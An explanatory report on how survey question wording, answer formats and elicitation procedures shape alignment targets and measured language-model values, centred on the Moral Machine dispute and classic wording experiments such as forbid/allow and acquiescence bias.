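# How question wording and format change survey-based alignment targets

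## What an alignment target is and how a survey produces one

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act on people's intentions or values. Someone has to write those values down in a form that can be used in training, and some developers now get them by surveying the public. Researchers also give questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chatbots, to find out which values appear in their answers. Survey researchers have known for decades that people's answers shift with a question's wording, the answer options and the order in which questions and options appear. Survey results may therefore reflect the questionnaire as well as the respondent, which is a problem for both uses.

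### From answers to a target

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) split aligning a model with human values into three stages: eliciting values from people, reconciling them, and training the model. The second stage produces the alignment target, which they define as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function, the score that training tries to raise. This report uses the term slightly more loosely, to mean any statement, dataset or set of weights that specifies what an AI system should value or do.

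Surveys belong to the elicitation stage. A survey is made up of items, each consisting of a question and its answer options. An item's response format is the kind of answer it allows, such as a choice between two options, a rating on a scale, or free text.

A public vote yields a target made of written principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 US adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's proposals. The team turned the statements with the broadest support across opinion groups into a list of principles and trained a model on it. Klingefjord and colleagues doubt that such votes capture values at all. One statement that drew agreement was "The AI should be fun", but two people who endorse it may mean quite different things by it.

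Pairwise choices yield numbers. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 289 people to give a single kidney to one of two fictional patients, who differed in age, drinking habits and history of skin cancer. Three attributes with two values each make eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs, and every participant went through all 28. The format was a forced choice, in which the respondent must pick one listed option and cannot decline or call it a tie. (The Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, also collected choices between two options.) To get from choices to weights, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each profile a score $p$ such that

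$$P(a \text{ chosen over } b) = \frac{p_a}{p_a + p_b}$$

In their illustration, 100 people judge each pair. They choose patient *a* over *b* 63 times, *a* over *c* 72 times, and *b* over *c* 58 times. With the score of *a* fixed at 1.00, the best-fitting scores are 0.57 for *b* and 0.40 for *c*. In the real data, the young, healthy, light-drinking patient scored 1.00 and the old, heavy-drinking patient with past cancer scored 0.003. The researchers then used the scores to break ties in a simulated kidney exchange when several ways of matching donors would help the same number of patients. Patients with the highest-scoring profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the lowest-scoring one.

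An earlier survey had already influenced these weights before anyone saw a pair. It supplied the attributes by asking 100 people what a kidney policy ought to take into account, and it gave age as an example. Age was then the most common answer, with 80 mentions, and Freedman and colleagues think the example probably led people to mention it.

Developers also use rankings. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate replies to each prompt. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and drafted changes to the document where the two differed.

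### Reading values off a model

When researchers survey a model, they mostly use questionnaires written for people. The two main sources are national opinion polls and the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs about religion, democracy, gender equality and similar subjects. Its organisers have completed seven waves in over 90 countries since 1981 with a common questionnaire, according to the European University Institute's data guide *World Values Survey*. An eighth wave began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned through 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* page.

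Borrowed items come with human answers attached, which makes comparison easy. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 poll questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, to nine language models. They compared each model's answers with those of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. For an item with $N$ ordered options, they number the options from 1 to $N$ and compute

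$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the average number of places by which answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose that everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always gives the next option, "a fair amount", scores 0.67 against that group, and one that always gives "not at all" scores 0. The average over all items is the model's "alignment" with the group. Santurkar and colleagues add that they do not regard the models as having opinions of their own. On their view the answers reflect the people who had a hand in designing the models.

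### How a person arrives at an answer

In the standard account of how people answer survey questions, a respondent understands the question, recalls relevant material, forms a judgement and selects a response. The survey researcher Roger Tourangeau set out this account in 1984 in a contribution to *Background Papers*, by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) applied it to questions about attitudes in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*. Wording mainly affects the first two steps and the answer scale mainly affects the last, while earlier questions can affect all four.

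Suppose a survey asks, "Should an AI assistant alert a doctor when a user describes dangerous symptoms?", with the options yes and no. The respondent first has to decide what the question means. "Alert" might mean phoning the doctor without the user's knowledge or sending a message the user has approved, and a different verb could suggest other actions. Earlier questions also influence how people interpret a question, especially when the subject is unfamiliar. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure proposal before the US Congress. Support was 27.5% when the question came straight after a block of questions on inflation, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions. Respondents had apparently taken the bill for an anti-inflation measure. In a replication with a different obscure issue, the effect disappeared once the wording made clear what the issue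 was.

Respondents recall only some of their relevant beliefs. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe recall as a kind of sampling that over-represents the beliefs that come to mind most easily, whether or not they are the most important. For example, a respondent will probably think of privacy after answering three questions about data leaks, but of ambulances after three about heart attacks.

The respondent then weighs these considerations and combines them into a judgement, perhaps by roughly averaging them. An earlier question can become the standard of comparison, so telling a doctor may seem mild after a question about telling the police.

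In the last step, respondents fit their answer to the options. Someone who thinks "only if the user consents" has to choose yes or no on this item, but could choose the middle of a five-point scale. The order of the options also matters. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* cites research in which telephone respondents tend to choose options late in the list, while people who fill in the form themselves tend to choose options near the top. Respondents may also change their answer before giving it, either to stay consistent with what they said earlier or to look good (social desirability bias).

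A person's answers can vary even when the attitude stored in memory stays the same, because each answer depends on what the person happened to recall and on the options offered.

The scheme is more useful for locating errors than for describing what every respondent does. Tourangeau acknowledged in the 1984 paper that some people choose an answer before the interviewer has finished the question. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (2018), he found the approach still productive but thought it neglected motivation and social setting. Two other accounts fill those gaps. One concerns satisficing, in which respondents cut the steps short once they have a passable answer. The other treats the interview as a conversation with its own rules.

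### How a language model produces an answer

Given any text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). There are two basic ways to get a survey answer from these probabilities.

The first method is to read the probabilities directly. The researcher gives the model the question with options labelled A, B, C and D, and looks at the probability it assigns to each letter as the next token. Suppose these are 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 and 0, and the remaining 0.50 is spread over tokens that are not options. The researcher discards that half and rescales the rest, which gives 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C. Santurkar and colleagues used this method but measured the option to refuse separately. The resulting "opinion" comes from a single calculation, without the model generating any text.

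The second way is to let the model generate text. The researcher can restrict the output to the listed options, or let the model write freely and then sort its response into one of them. In either case, reasoning models generate a long stretch of reasoning before they reply.

The choice between these procedures affects the answers. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight of them across ten models and four political surveys, using 32 million simulated responses. The researchers gave each model a description of a real respondent and had it predict that person's answer. On two German election surveys, accuracy varied by more than 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1, among set-ups that beat a simple baseline. They also presented the options as full text and as lettered lists, each in original and reversed order, and measured agreement across the four versions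 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For the largest models, agreement was 0.27 when the researchers read the first token's probabilities and 0.74 when they restricted the output to valid options. These figures are for predicting other people's answers. When a questionnaire is meant to measure a model's own default values, there is no true answer to score the procedures against, so it is harder to choose between them.

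None of this requires the four human steps. The probability a model assigns to the letter A may depend on the content of option A, but it may also depend on how often A follows a list of that shape in the training text. Good predictions do not show that a model takes the human steps either. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), language models did not always fill in missing survey answers better than simple measures of similarity in meaning between texts, which involve no weighing of considerations. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) likens model output to human satisficing, since both can look adequate without deep engagement. The comparison fits the output, but a person who satisfices skips steps they could have taken, and nobody has shown that a language model can take those steps. A remedy that works on people by slowing them down or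 refreshing their memory may have no effect on a model, or a different effect.

### Testing the questionnaire

A wording effect is a change in answers caused by phrasing a question differently while asking about the same thing. Survey researchers detect wording effects with a split-ballot experiment, in which they randomly divide a sample in half and give each half a different version of the question. Because the split is random, the two halves should hold similar views, so a gap larger than sampling error must come from the questionnaire. In a 2005 Pew survey, 51% favoured a law letting doctors "give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives". Among those asked about doctors assisting such patients "in committing suicide", 44% were in favour.

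In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, half read the invented item with the wording "alert a doctor", and 62% of them say yes. The other half read "report the user to a doctor", and 48% say yes. With 500 people in each half, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about six points, so this 14-point gap is a wording effect if both versions describe the same act. A critic could argue that they don't, since "report" suggests wrongdoing, and the experiment cannot settle that dispute about meaning.

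Suppose the researchers come back two weeks later with the same forms, and 95% of people repeat their answer. Both versions then have high reliability, the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. But they cannot both have high validity, the degree to which an instrument measures what it is said to measure. If the true share of people who want the assistant to contact a doctor is 62%, the second version misses it by 14 points, and repeating the survey will not correct the error.

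Researchers can check answers to factual questions against outside sources, as when one of the *Background Papers* describes comparing what people say about visits to the doctor with official records. No such records exist for values, so evidence of validity has to be indirect, such as whether answers to related items correlate as expected. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) applies this kind of test to 47 generative models, examining the reliability of their answers on four survey scales and the correlations between items. *Large language models and surveys*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, warns that conclusions about a model's values are brittle if the survey is not a valid instrument for models.

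### Measuring what nobody has defined

Judging whether an instrument is valid requires knowing what it is supposed to measure, and alignment papers often leave this undefined. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment published between 2016 and 2024 for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They found that 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by "values", yet 90% treat values as measurable. In 82%, preferences stand in for values, typically a rater's choice between two model outputs, and 91% refer to no specific group of people whose values the system should follow.

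The review was itself a questionnaire that the team filled in about each paper, so the same tests apply to it. Two members rated every paper. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but two people who each answered "no" at random 79% of the time would agree on about two thirds of the papers. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.25 for this question and 0.27 for measurability. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, though a majority as large as 79% would still be a majority after a good deal of coding error. The team drew its sample from papers that cite four influential works, including the ones that popularised training on human preference comparisons. Papers that cite those works are more likely than others to equate values with preferences, so the figure for preferences may be too high.

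## The Moral Machine dispute: one question asked in several formats

Most value surveys ask each question in a single format, which makes it hard to tell how much the format affects the answers. By contrast, the Moral Machine's creators and their critics have asked people in half a dozen ways since 2016 whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Some answers barely change between formats, while others reverse.

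### Forty million choices between two accidents

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories to a website that went online in June 2016. Each screen showed a car whose brakes had failed and two possible outcomes. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. Visitors answered "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking one of the two outcomes. They could not answer that the car should ignore who the victims were.

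Awad and colleagues presented the dilemmas in sessions of 13. One was entirely random. The other twelve covered six contrasts, with two dilemmas each: women and men, young and old, fit and unfit, high and low social status (executives and homeless people), humans and pets, and more and fewer lives. They also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

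This randomisation let the researchers separate the influence of each attribute from the rest. The statistic they used is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the difference an attribute makes to a character's chance of survival, averaged over all the other attributes. For age it is

$$P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old}) = 0.49$$

In an age dilemma, either the younger or the older group survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1. A difference of 0.49 therefore means that visitors spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the nine values, which range from 0.58 for sparing humans over pets to 0.06 for staying on course. The value for sparing women over men is 0.12, which means that visitors spared the women about 56% of the time.

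An AMCE is an average over choices, so very different populations can produce the same value. A value of 0.12 for gender could mean that everyone leans slightly towards saving women, or that 12% of people always save women and the other 88% ignore gender. A value of zero could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two equally large camps hold opposite views.

Awad and colleagues called the three largest preferences (for humans, for more lives and for the young) possible building blocks for machine ethics. They noted that the preference for the young conflicts with rules that a German government commission proposed in 2017, which forbid any distinction based on personal features such as age. They thought governments need not follow the public on this, but should expect a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices children. They also acknowledged that their participants were self-selected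 and might not represent their countries.

### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the public may not hold these preferences. Someone who wants a car to ignore gender cannot express that by choosing between a man and a woman. They tested this in April 2019 with a split-ballot experiment on samples that roughly matched the US and UK populations. In one version, 1,129 people answered eight questions about how to program self-driving cars, such as whether to kill children and save elderly people or the reverse. In the other, 1,223 people answered the same questions but could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

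Among people given only two options, 87.7% would save women over men, but 97.9% of those given a third option, equal treatment, chose it. The change was smaller for age. The share who would save the young was 96.1% with two options and 22.2% with three, with 77.3% choosing equal treatment. Among people given the third option, it was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more lives or fewer.

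Bigman and Gray excluded from their analysis 647 people who failed at least one attention check. One check asked whether the survey had offered equal treatment as an answer, so people who were offered that option but overlooked it were excluded. This may have raised the equality figures somewhat, but not enough to change the overall result for gender. Even if all 647 had been in the group offered equal treatment and had wanted to save one gender, 64% of the enlarged group would still have chosen equal treatment.

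The experiment also contains a less noticed format effect. Moral Machine choices favoured women about 56% of the time, while 87.7% of people favoured them in Bigman and Gray's two-option version. Neither format let people decline. But a Moral Machine visitor could decide a gender dilemma on other grounds, such as who was crossing legally, whereas the policy question mentioned only gender. A slight preference for women can therefore decide someone's answer to the policy question even if it rarely affects their choices in the dilemmas. The two samples also differ, so the format may not account for the whole gap.

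"Treat equally" is an attractive answer because it does not mention killing anyone. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second survey, of 843 Americans, in which the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), and 61.1% wanted them to ignore age. But 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

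In a third study, 993 people chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car decided by features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake and whether it would have to swerve. The other also considered personal features like age, gender and status. Most people (89.9%) chose the first car. But this too was a forced choice between two bundles of features, and neither car matched the views of someone who wanted cars to spare children but ignore gender and status. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people want cars to consider age.

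### The creators' reply

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues agreed that how researchers measure these preferences can affect the results, and that Moral Machine visitors could not explicitly ask for equal treatment. But they also raised several objections.

Their first objection was to the wording. Two of the three options described a killing, while "treat equally" sounded purely positive. They suggested that an equally accurate wording of the third option would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They regarded the wording of Bigman and Gray's second survey as halfway between these two versions, and it had already reduced the share of equality answers by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

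The figures for saving more lives support the objection to the original wording. The share of people who chose to treat the lives of few and many equally fell from 39.7% to 17.9% after the rewording, so many of the original answers were probably reactions to an appealing phrase. It is also hard to say what a car with that instruction would do. Part of the drop may come from a change of sample, however, because the two surveys were not a split-ballot experiment. The original samples were British and American and roughly representative, while the later one consisted of American workers on Mechanical Turk. For gender, the drop was only about five points, and wording could not plausibly explain the majority who chose equal treatment.

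Awad and colleagues also argued that the Moral Machine had allowed visitors to favor equal treatment. Every dilemma involved at least two attributes, so a visitor who thought cars should ignore age could decide by another attribute. If millions had done so, age would have ranked last among the attributes.

This is correct as arithmetic, but it requires people to invent a rule and apply it through 13 dilemmas. Judging by the published numbers, many did not. Suppose that everyone who wants cars to ignore status also ignores it when choosing, and that everyone else always spares the person of higher status. With 84.7% in favour of ignoring status, its AMCE could then be at most 0.15. The Moral Machine's value was 0.35. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.07 for gender, against an actual value of 0.12, and 0.39 for age, against 0.49. These gaps are only suggestive because the populations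 differ, but they are what one would expect if people let personal features influence their choices in a dilemma and reject those features when asked for a policy. Awad and colleagues allow for something like this, saying that the two methods may tap different parts of preferences that have not yet settled.

### Where the sliders started

The reply's main evidence came from an unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After 13 dilemmas, visitors could agree to help the researchers understand their decisions. Those who agreed saw one slider for each of the nine attributes. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and users could choose equal treatment by putting it in the middle. No option contained the word "kill". Of the people who saw the page, 585,531 (more than 99%) moved at least one slider.

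For four attributes, the slider answers clearly favoured one side: humans over pets, more lives over fewer, young over old, and law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers. These preferences had also been strong in the dilemmas. For another four (gender, fitness, passengers or pedestrians, and swerving or staying on course), users most often chose the middle, and their preferences in the dilemmas had been weak. Social status was the exception, because users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often chose equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues took this as a sign of an implicit bias that users would probably not want a car to act on.

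Each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's own preference, calculated from the choices that user had just made, rather than in the middle. Someone who had spared the young in the dilemmas would find the age slider already on the young side. People who adjust a number from a given starting point tend to stop too early, and Paulo and colleagues point out that users may also have been reluctant to contradict their earlier decisions. Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis using only sliders that users had actually moved, and found the same pattern. That excludes sliders left alone out of laziness, but a slider moved a short way is still influenced by its starting point.

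Both influences move the slider positions closer to the results of the dilemmas. Agreement between the sliders and the dilemmas is therefore weak evidence that people endorse the preference for the young, because some agreement would appear even if they did not. Disagreement is more informative, since users who moved the status slider to the middle did so despite both influences. The researchers could have measured the size of the effect by starting the sliders at random positions for half the users.

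It is also unclear what the users thought they were reporting. The reply describes the sliders as expressing how important each attribute *should* be, while the 2018 article describes them as recording the "self-perceived importance" of the attributes in the users' decisions. On the article's reading, a person who had mostly spared children and regretted it would still leave the slider near the baby, because it accurately described their choices.

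### What "equally" tells a car to do

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, think that Bigman's earlier option of treating people equally was too vague. They take equal treatment to mean impartiality, which only rules out certain reasons for a decision. A car that ignores gender still needs some way to choose whom to hit. Suppose it can avoid a woman in its path only by hitting a man. A car that always stays on course kills the woman, while one that chooses at random gives each an even chance. Both are impartial about gender. If there are three people on one side and one on the other, a car that chooses at random kills the three half the time.

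In November 2023 the researchers put nine questions to 102 people. Each of three dilemmas (a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, a man or a woman) appeared three times, with a different impartial third option each time: the car took no action, chose at random, or alternated between the two kinds of victim. People chose the impartial option 76.1% of the time when it meant inaction, 67.0% when it meant random choice and 61.1% when it meant alternation.

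The researchers conclude that inaction is the most attractive rule. However, participants never chose directly between inaction and random choice, so the ranking is based on how often they chose each rule over the two options that picked a victim by type. The sample was also small, and participants were told to watch for differences between similar-looking options, which may have encouraged them to answer the versions differently. Still, the result complicates earlier work that offered people random choice as the fair alternative. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people accept a random choice because it is impartial, rather than because they like lotteries.

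Averaged over the three rules, 89.5% chose impartiality for gender and 73.5% for status, but only 41.2% for age. The remaining 58.8% wanted to save the child. Across the surveys, support for ignoring age was 77.3% when the option was "treat equally", 61.1% when the car decided without considering personal features, and 41.2% when the option named a concrete rule. The samples and years also differ, so these gaps can't be attributed to wording alone. But a developer who had run only one of these surveys would have found a clear majority, for ignoring age in the first two and for saving the child in the third.

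### The missing option outside road accidents

The same gap exists wherever a survey offers two options and the respondent wants neither. In the kidney survey, for example, a person who would have drawn lots had to name a winner 28 times. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, using 307 dilemmas, about half based on film plots and half on situations an AI system might face. People and 15 language models judged each dilemma with its two original options, and again with two more. One added option was a compromise that kept something from each side, and the other changed the terms of the conflict.

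Human participants chose one of the two added options about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had picked at random among all four. The compromise drew 35% to 38% of choices, against 25% expected by chance. The language models chose the additions 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% of the time when GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, had written them. Human participants chose both sets of additions at almost the same rate. The two sets belonged to different dilemmas, so the comparison does not prove that models prefer text written by a model.

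These additions also differ from Bigman and Gray's because a compromise gives the respondent something better to do, whereas a car that treats everyone equally still kills somebody. In the film-based dilemmas about safety and security, Choi and colleagues found that the added options were rarely popular. The Moral Machine dispute shows that when researchers add an opt-out to fix a forced choice, they need to test its wording as much as that of the original options.

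### Which conclusions survive

The table compares the dilemmas with three formats that allowed people to decline. The "ignore it" figures are the shares of people or answers in favor of the car disregarding the feature.

| Preference | AMCE in the dilemmas | Ignore it: reworded option | Ignore it: concrete rule | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 17.9% | not asked | more lives |
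| Young over old | 0.49 | 61.1% | 41.2% | young |
| Law-abiding over jaywalking | 0.35 | at most 46.9% | not asked | law-abiding |
| High status over low | 0.35 | 84.7% | 73.5% | equal |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | 88.8% | not asked | equal |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 92.6% | 89.5% | equal |

The preference for saving more lives appears in every format, and it kept a 60% majority even when people could choose the attractive "treat equally" option. The preference for humans over pets is probably just as solid, but Bigman and Gray did not ask about it, and the sliders are a weak test. People reject gender, fitness and social status as grounds for a decision in every format that lets them say so. In the dilemmas, people who have to choose do tend to save women, but a choice made with no other answer available is a poor basis for programming a car.

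Almost nobody in any format wants to save the old at the expense of the young, but whether a majority wants cars to favor the young depends on how the alternative is worded. Wording also changes the result for lawfulness. Equal treatment was the most common answer in Bigman and Gray's first survey, while a majority in their second chose to spare the law-abiding. The supposed conflict between the public and the German rules therefore disappears for gender and status but remains unresolved for age.

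Researchers continue to use the original choices as a record of what people want. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats 137 countries as voters in simulated elections, with moral preferences taken from the Moral Machine data. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures a language model's alignment by the distance between its nine AMCE values and the human ones, so that a smaller distance counts as better. Consider a model that ignores age, gender, fitness and status and matches the human values exactly on the other five attributes. Its distance would be

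$$\sqrt{0.49^2 + 0.12^2 + 0.16^2 + 0.35^2} \approx 0.63$$

A model that chose at random in every dilemma would score about 1.07 on this measure of distance from human preferences. A model that ignored personal features, as most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to do, would score more than half that.

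## How wording changes people's answers

In the Moral Machine dispute, "treat equally" and "indiscriminately kill" were rival descriptions of the same car behaviour. A difference in answers is a wording effect only if both versions of the question are about the same thing, which is often hard to judge.

### Same question or a different one

Two wordings are logically equivalent if the answer to one settles the answer to the other. For example, someone who thinks a speech should not be allowed must, to be consistent, also think it should be forbidden. Wordings differ in connotation if they convey the same facts and ask for the same decision but bring different associations to mind, and logically equivalent wordings can differ in this way. Two wordings ask different questions if a careful person could answer them differently without contradiction.

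The word "freedom" is a fairly clean example of how connotation affects answers. In a 1974 US telephone survey, Schuman and Presser asked whether someone who opposes all religion should "be allowed to speak" in the respondent's town, and 65.8% said yes. With the wording "be allowed the freedom to speak", 71.7% said yes. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. They found the effect in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. They conclude that the word increases support only where people prize freedom. They judged how much people prize it partly from national anthems, so the explanation is tentative, but the results show that a word's connotation in one country can be missing in another.

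Polls about AI often differ in what they ask. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Later that month the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that 28% worried at least a fair amount in daily life about AI's negative effects. A person can, without contradiction, be concerned about extinction but not worry about AI in daily life. Rethink Priorities points out that "concerned" might mean thinking the outcome likely, thinking it terrible or feeling anxious about it. Similarly, in a 2025 Ipsos poll Americans split almost evenly on whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, while in a Pew poll far more were concerned about AI than excited. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes interviews with 500 US adults, who pictured different things when they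 read "AI".

Other cases are harder to classify. Greenberg and Harris (2022), in *Our research shows how word choice can have a huge impact*, asked mostly conservative Americans whether the country spends too little on defence. Of those who first read defence's share of all federal spending, 62% said too little. Of those who first read its share of discretionary spending, a smaller total that makes defence look bigger, 26.5% said too little. Both figures were true and the question was the same, but the two groups had different evidence, so both could have answered sensibly. Greenberg and Harris tested seven pieces of information, and this gap is the largest between any two of them.

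People can interpret the same question differently. Greenberg and Harris describe a questionnaire on delusions that asked whether insects crawled on the respondent. When asked to explain their answers, some respondents who had said yes turned out to have lice. Greenberg and Harris also describe a dispute over whether ordinary people accept that "ought implies can", the principle that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. An influential experiment had found that most people reject it. The philosopher Kyle Thompson then asked participants for their reasons and found that about 90% accepted the principle but had read the scenarios differently from the researchers.

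### Forbid and allow

In the best-known wording experiment, from 1940, Donald Rugg asked one random half of a US sample, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" For the other half, he replaced "allow" with "forbid". Frankovic reports in *Forbid Or Allow?* that 75% of the first half would not allow the speeches, but only 54% of the second half would forbid them.

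The direction of this result is dependable, but its size is much less so. Silber and colleagues report that a later project replicated it in 36 samples from ten countries and in seven languages. Frankovic, who ran surveys for CBS News, cites two American experiments from 1989. In one, 19% said the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% said it should not allow them. In the other, 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it. In New Zealand that year, 13% agreed that the law should allow speeches promoting racism, but 31% disagreed that it should forbid them. Frankovic regards gaps of ten points or more as the exception.

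Bregje Holleman pooled all the forbid/allow research since 1940 in a meta-analysis, *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010). The asymmetry held across questions and experiments. Holleman calls the mean effect "quite large" and describes a "huge variance" around it. Part of the variation depended on the combination of how complex the issue was and how the question was written. Holleman takes this as a sign that the strength of people's attitudes matters.

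Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* notes that Rugg thought "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious. That may be true of speeches, but it doesn't explain why the same effect occurs with other topics. There are two competing explanations that are more general.

One explanation is that people who don't care either way say no to both "forbid" and "allow". Hippler and Schwarz proposed this in *Not forbidding isn't allowing* and supported it with four experiments on 1,008 German adults. To see how this could produce Rugg's percentages, suppose that out of 100 people, 54 oppose the speeches, 25 want to permit them and 21 are indifferent. If the indifferent people say no to whichever question they get, 54 people will say yes to "forbid" and 75 will say no to "allow", without anyone misunderstanding the question or contradicting themselves.

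The other explanation is that people hold an attitude but translate it differently into yes and no depending on the verb. If opposition to the speeches is scored from 0 to 10, people might say "yes, forbid" only from 7 upwards, because it sounds drastic, but "no, don't allow" from 4 upwards. Someone mildly opposed, at 5, would then refuse both to allow the speeches and to forbid them. Holleman defends a version of this account in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006), based on ten experiments. The extreme sound of the verbs explained only part of the effect. Answers to "allow" questions also had a less definite meaning than answers to "forbid" questions. For example, "yes, allow" may mean putting up with something to one person and approving of it to another.

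Either account can reproduce Rugg's percentages exactly, so the gap itself cannot decide between them. They differ over who is in it: people with no view, or people with moderate views. If indifference were the whole explanation, the gap should disappear when respondents can take a position in the middle. Frankovic reports that similar gaps have turned up on some questions with a scale of answers, which suggests that indifference is not enough. (The effects of middle options themselves are a matter for the next section.)

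If Holleman is right, "forbid" and "allow" measure the same attitude about equally well, although "allow" does so less uniformly. A survey that uses one verb throughout can then still show which of two practices people oppose more, but not what percentage of people want a ban. That percentage depends on how strongly someone must oppose a practice before they answer "yes" to "forbid" or "no" to "allow", and this differs between the verbs.

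Asking whether to "forbid" or "allow" something can also affect how people judge arguments about it. In the three experiments in *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 655 participants read arguments for and against genetically modified crops, euthanasia or barbecues in public places. Those who considered whether to forbid the thing judged the arguments more even-handedly and changed their attitudes more than those who considered whether to allow it. So when a survey presents arguments before a vote, the choice of verb may affect both how people judge the arguments and how they vote.

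### Saying yes to both versions

In the forbid/allow experiments, people say no to both questions more often than is logically consistent. Acquiescence, the tendency to answer "agree", "yes" or "true" whatever the statement says, has the opposite result. The usual explanations for acquiescence are personality, deference to the person asking, and a rule of thumb people use when they don't know the answer.

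Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, measured acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, using 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. They wrote a reversed version of each statement, such as "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump", and randomly chose which version each respondent saw. Without acquiescence bias, the share of respondents who call the original true should equal the share who call the reversal false. In 52 of the 53 cases, the original version produced a higher estimate of belief than the reversed one.

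Among the largest gaps was one on a true statement, that the FBI director had told Congress about new Clinton emails shortly before the 2016 election. The original wording put belief at 64% and the reversed wording at 22%. Hill and Roberts assume that acquiescence adds the same amount $\delta$ to one version as it takes from the other. If $b$ is the true share of believers, then

$$b + \delta = 64 \qquad b - \delta = 22$$

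which gives $b = 43$ and $\delta = 21$. On this reckoning the original wording overstated belief by 21 points, or about half of the true figure. This is in line with their headline result that acquiescence inflates some estimates by up to 50%. The assumption of symmetry is untested, as they say themselves.

Reversed statements that weren't true opposites don't explain the overall result. Hill and Roberts looked separately at 35 questions in which they had done little more than add or remove "not", and the average acquiescence there was 8.9 points, against 7.3 for the more doubtful reversals. Poor reversals may still explain individual cases. For example, 24% agreed that "sometimes regular people need to be a little violent" to get votes counted correctly, while only 12% disagreed with the reversed statement. But the reversal left out "sometimes", so a person who thinks violence is very occasionally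 necessary might agree with both statements.

Most of these questions concern facts that respondents may never have heard of, which is when people are most tempted to fall back on "true". A few are closer to values. In one, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept the result of an election they narrowly lose, but only 52% disagreed when the statement said they "need not" accept it. Acquiescence can evidently affect answers about how people ought to behave, though a handful of items is limited evidence.

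The size of the effect also depends on who is answering. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) reanalysed part of the data and found a coding error that gave fourteen respondents a value of −3105 for education. Without those respondents, people with postgraduate degrees were the most prone to acquiescence, which contradicts decades of earlier findings. Cruz and colleagues suspected that some respondents were inventing their degrees and clicking through the questions. In August 2025 they repeated the experiment with 2,193 people from the original online supplier and 3,036 from a better one, where they could check reported education against the supplier's records.

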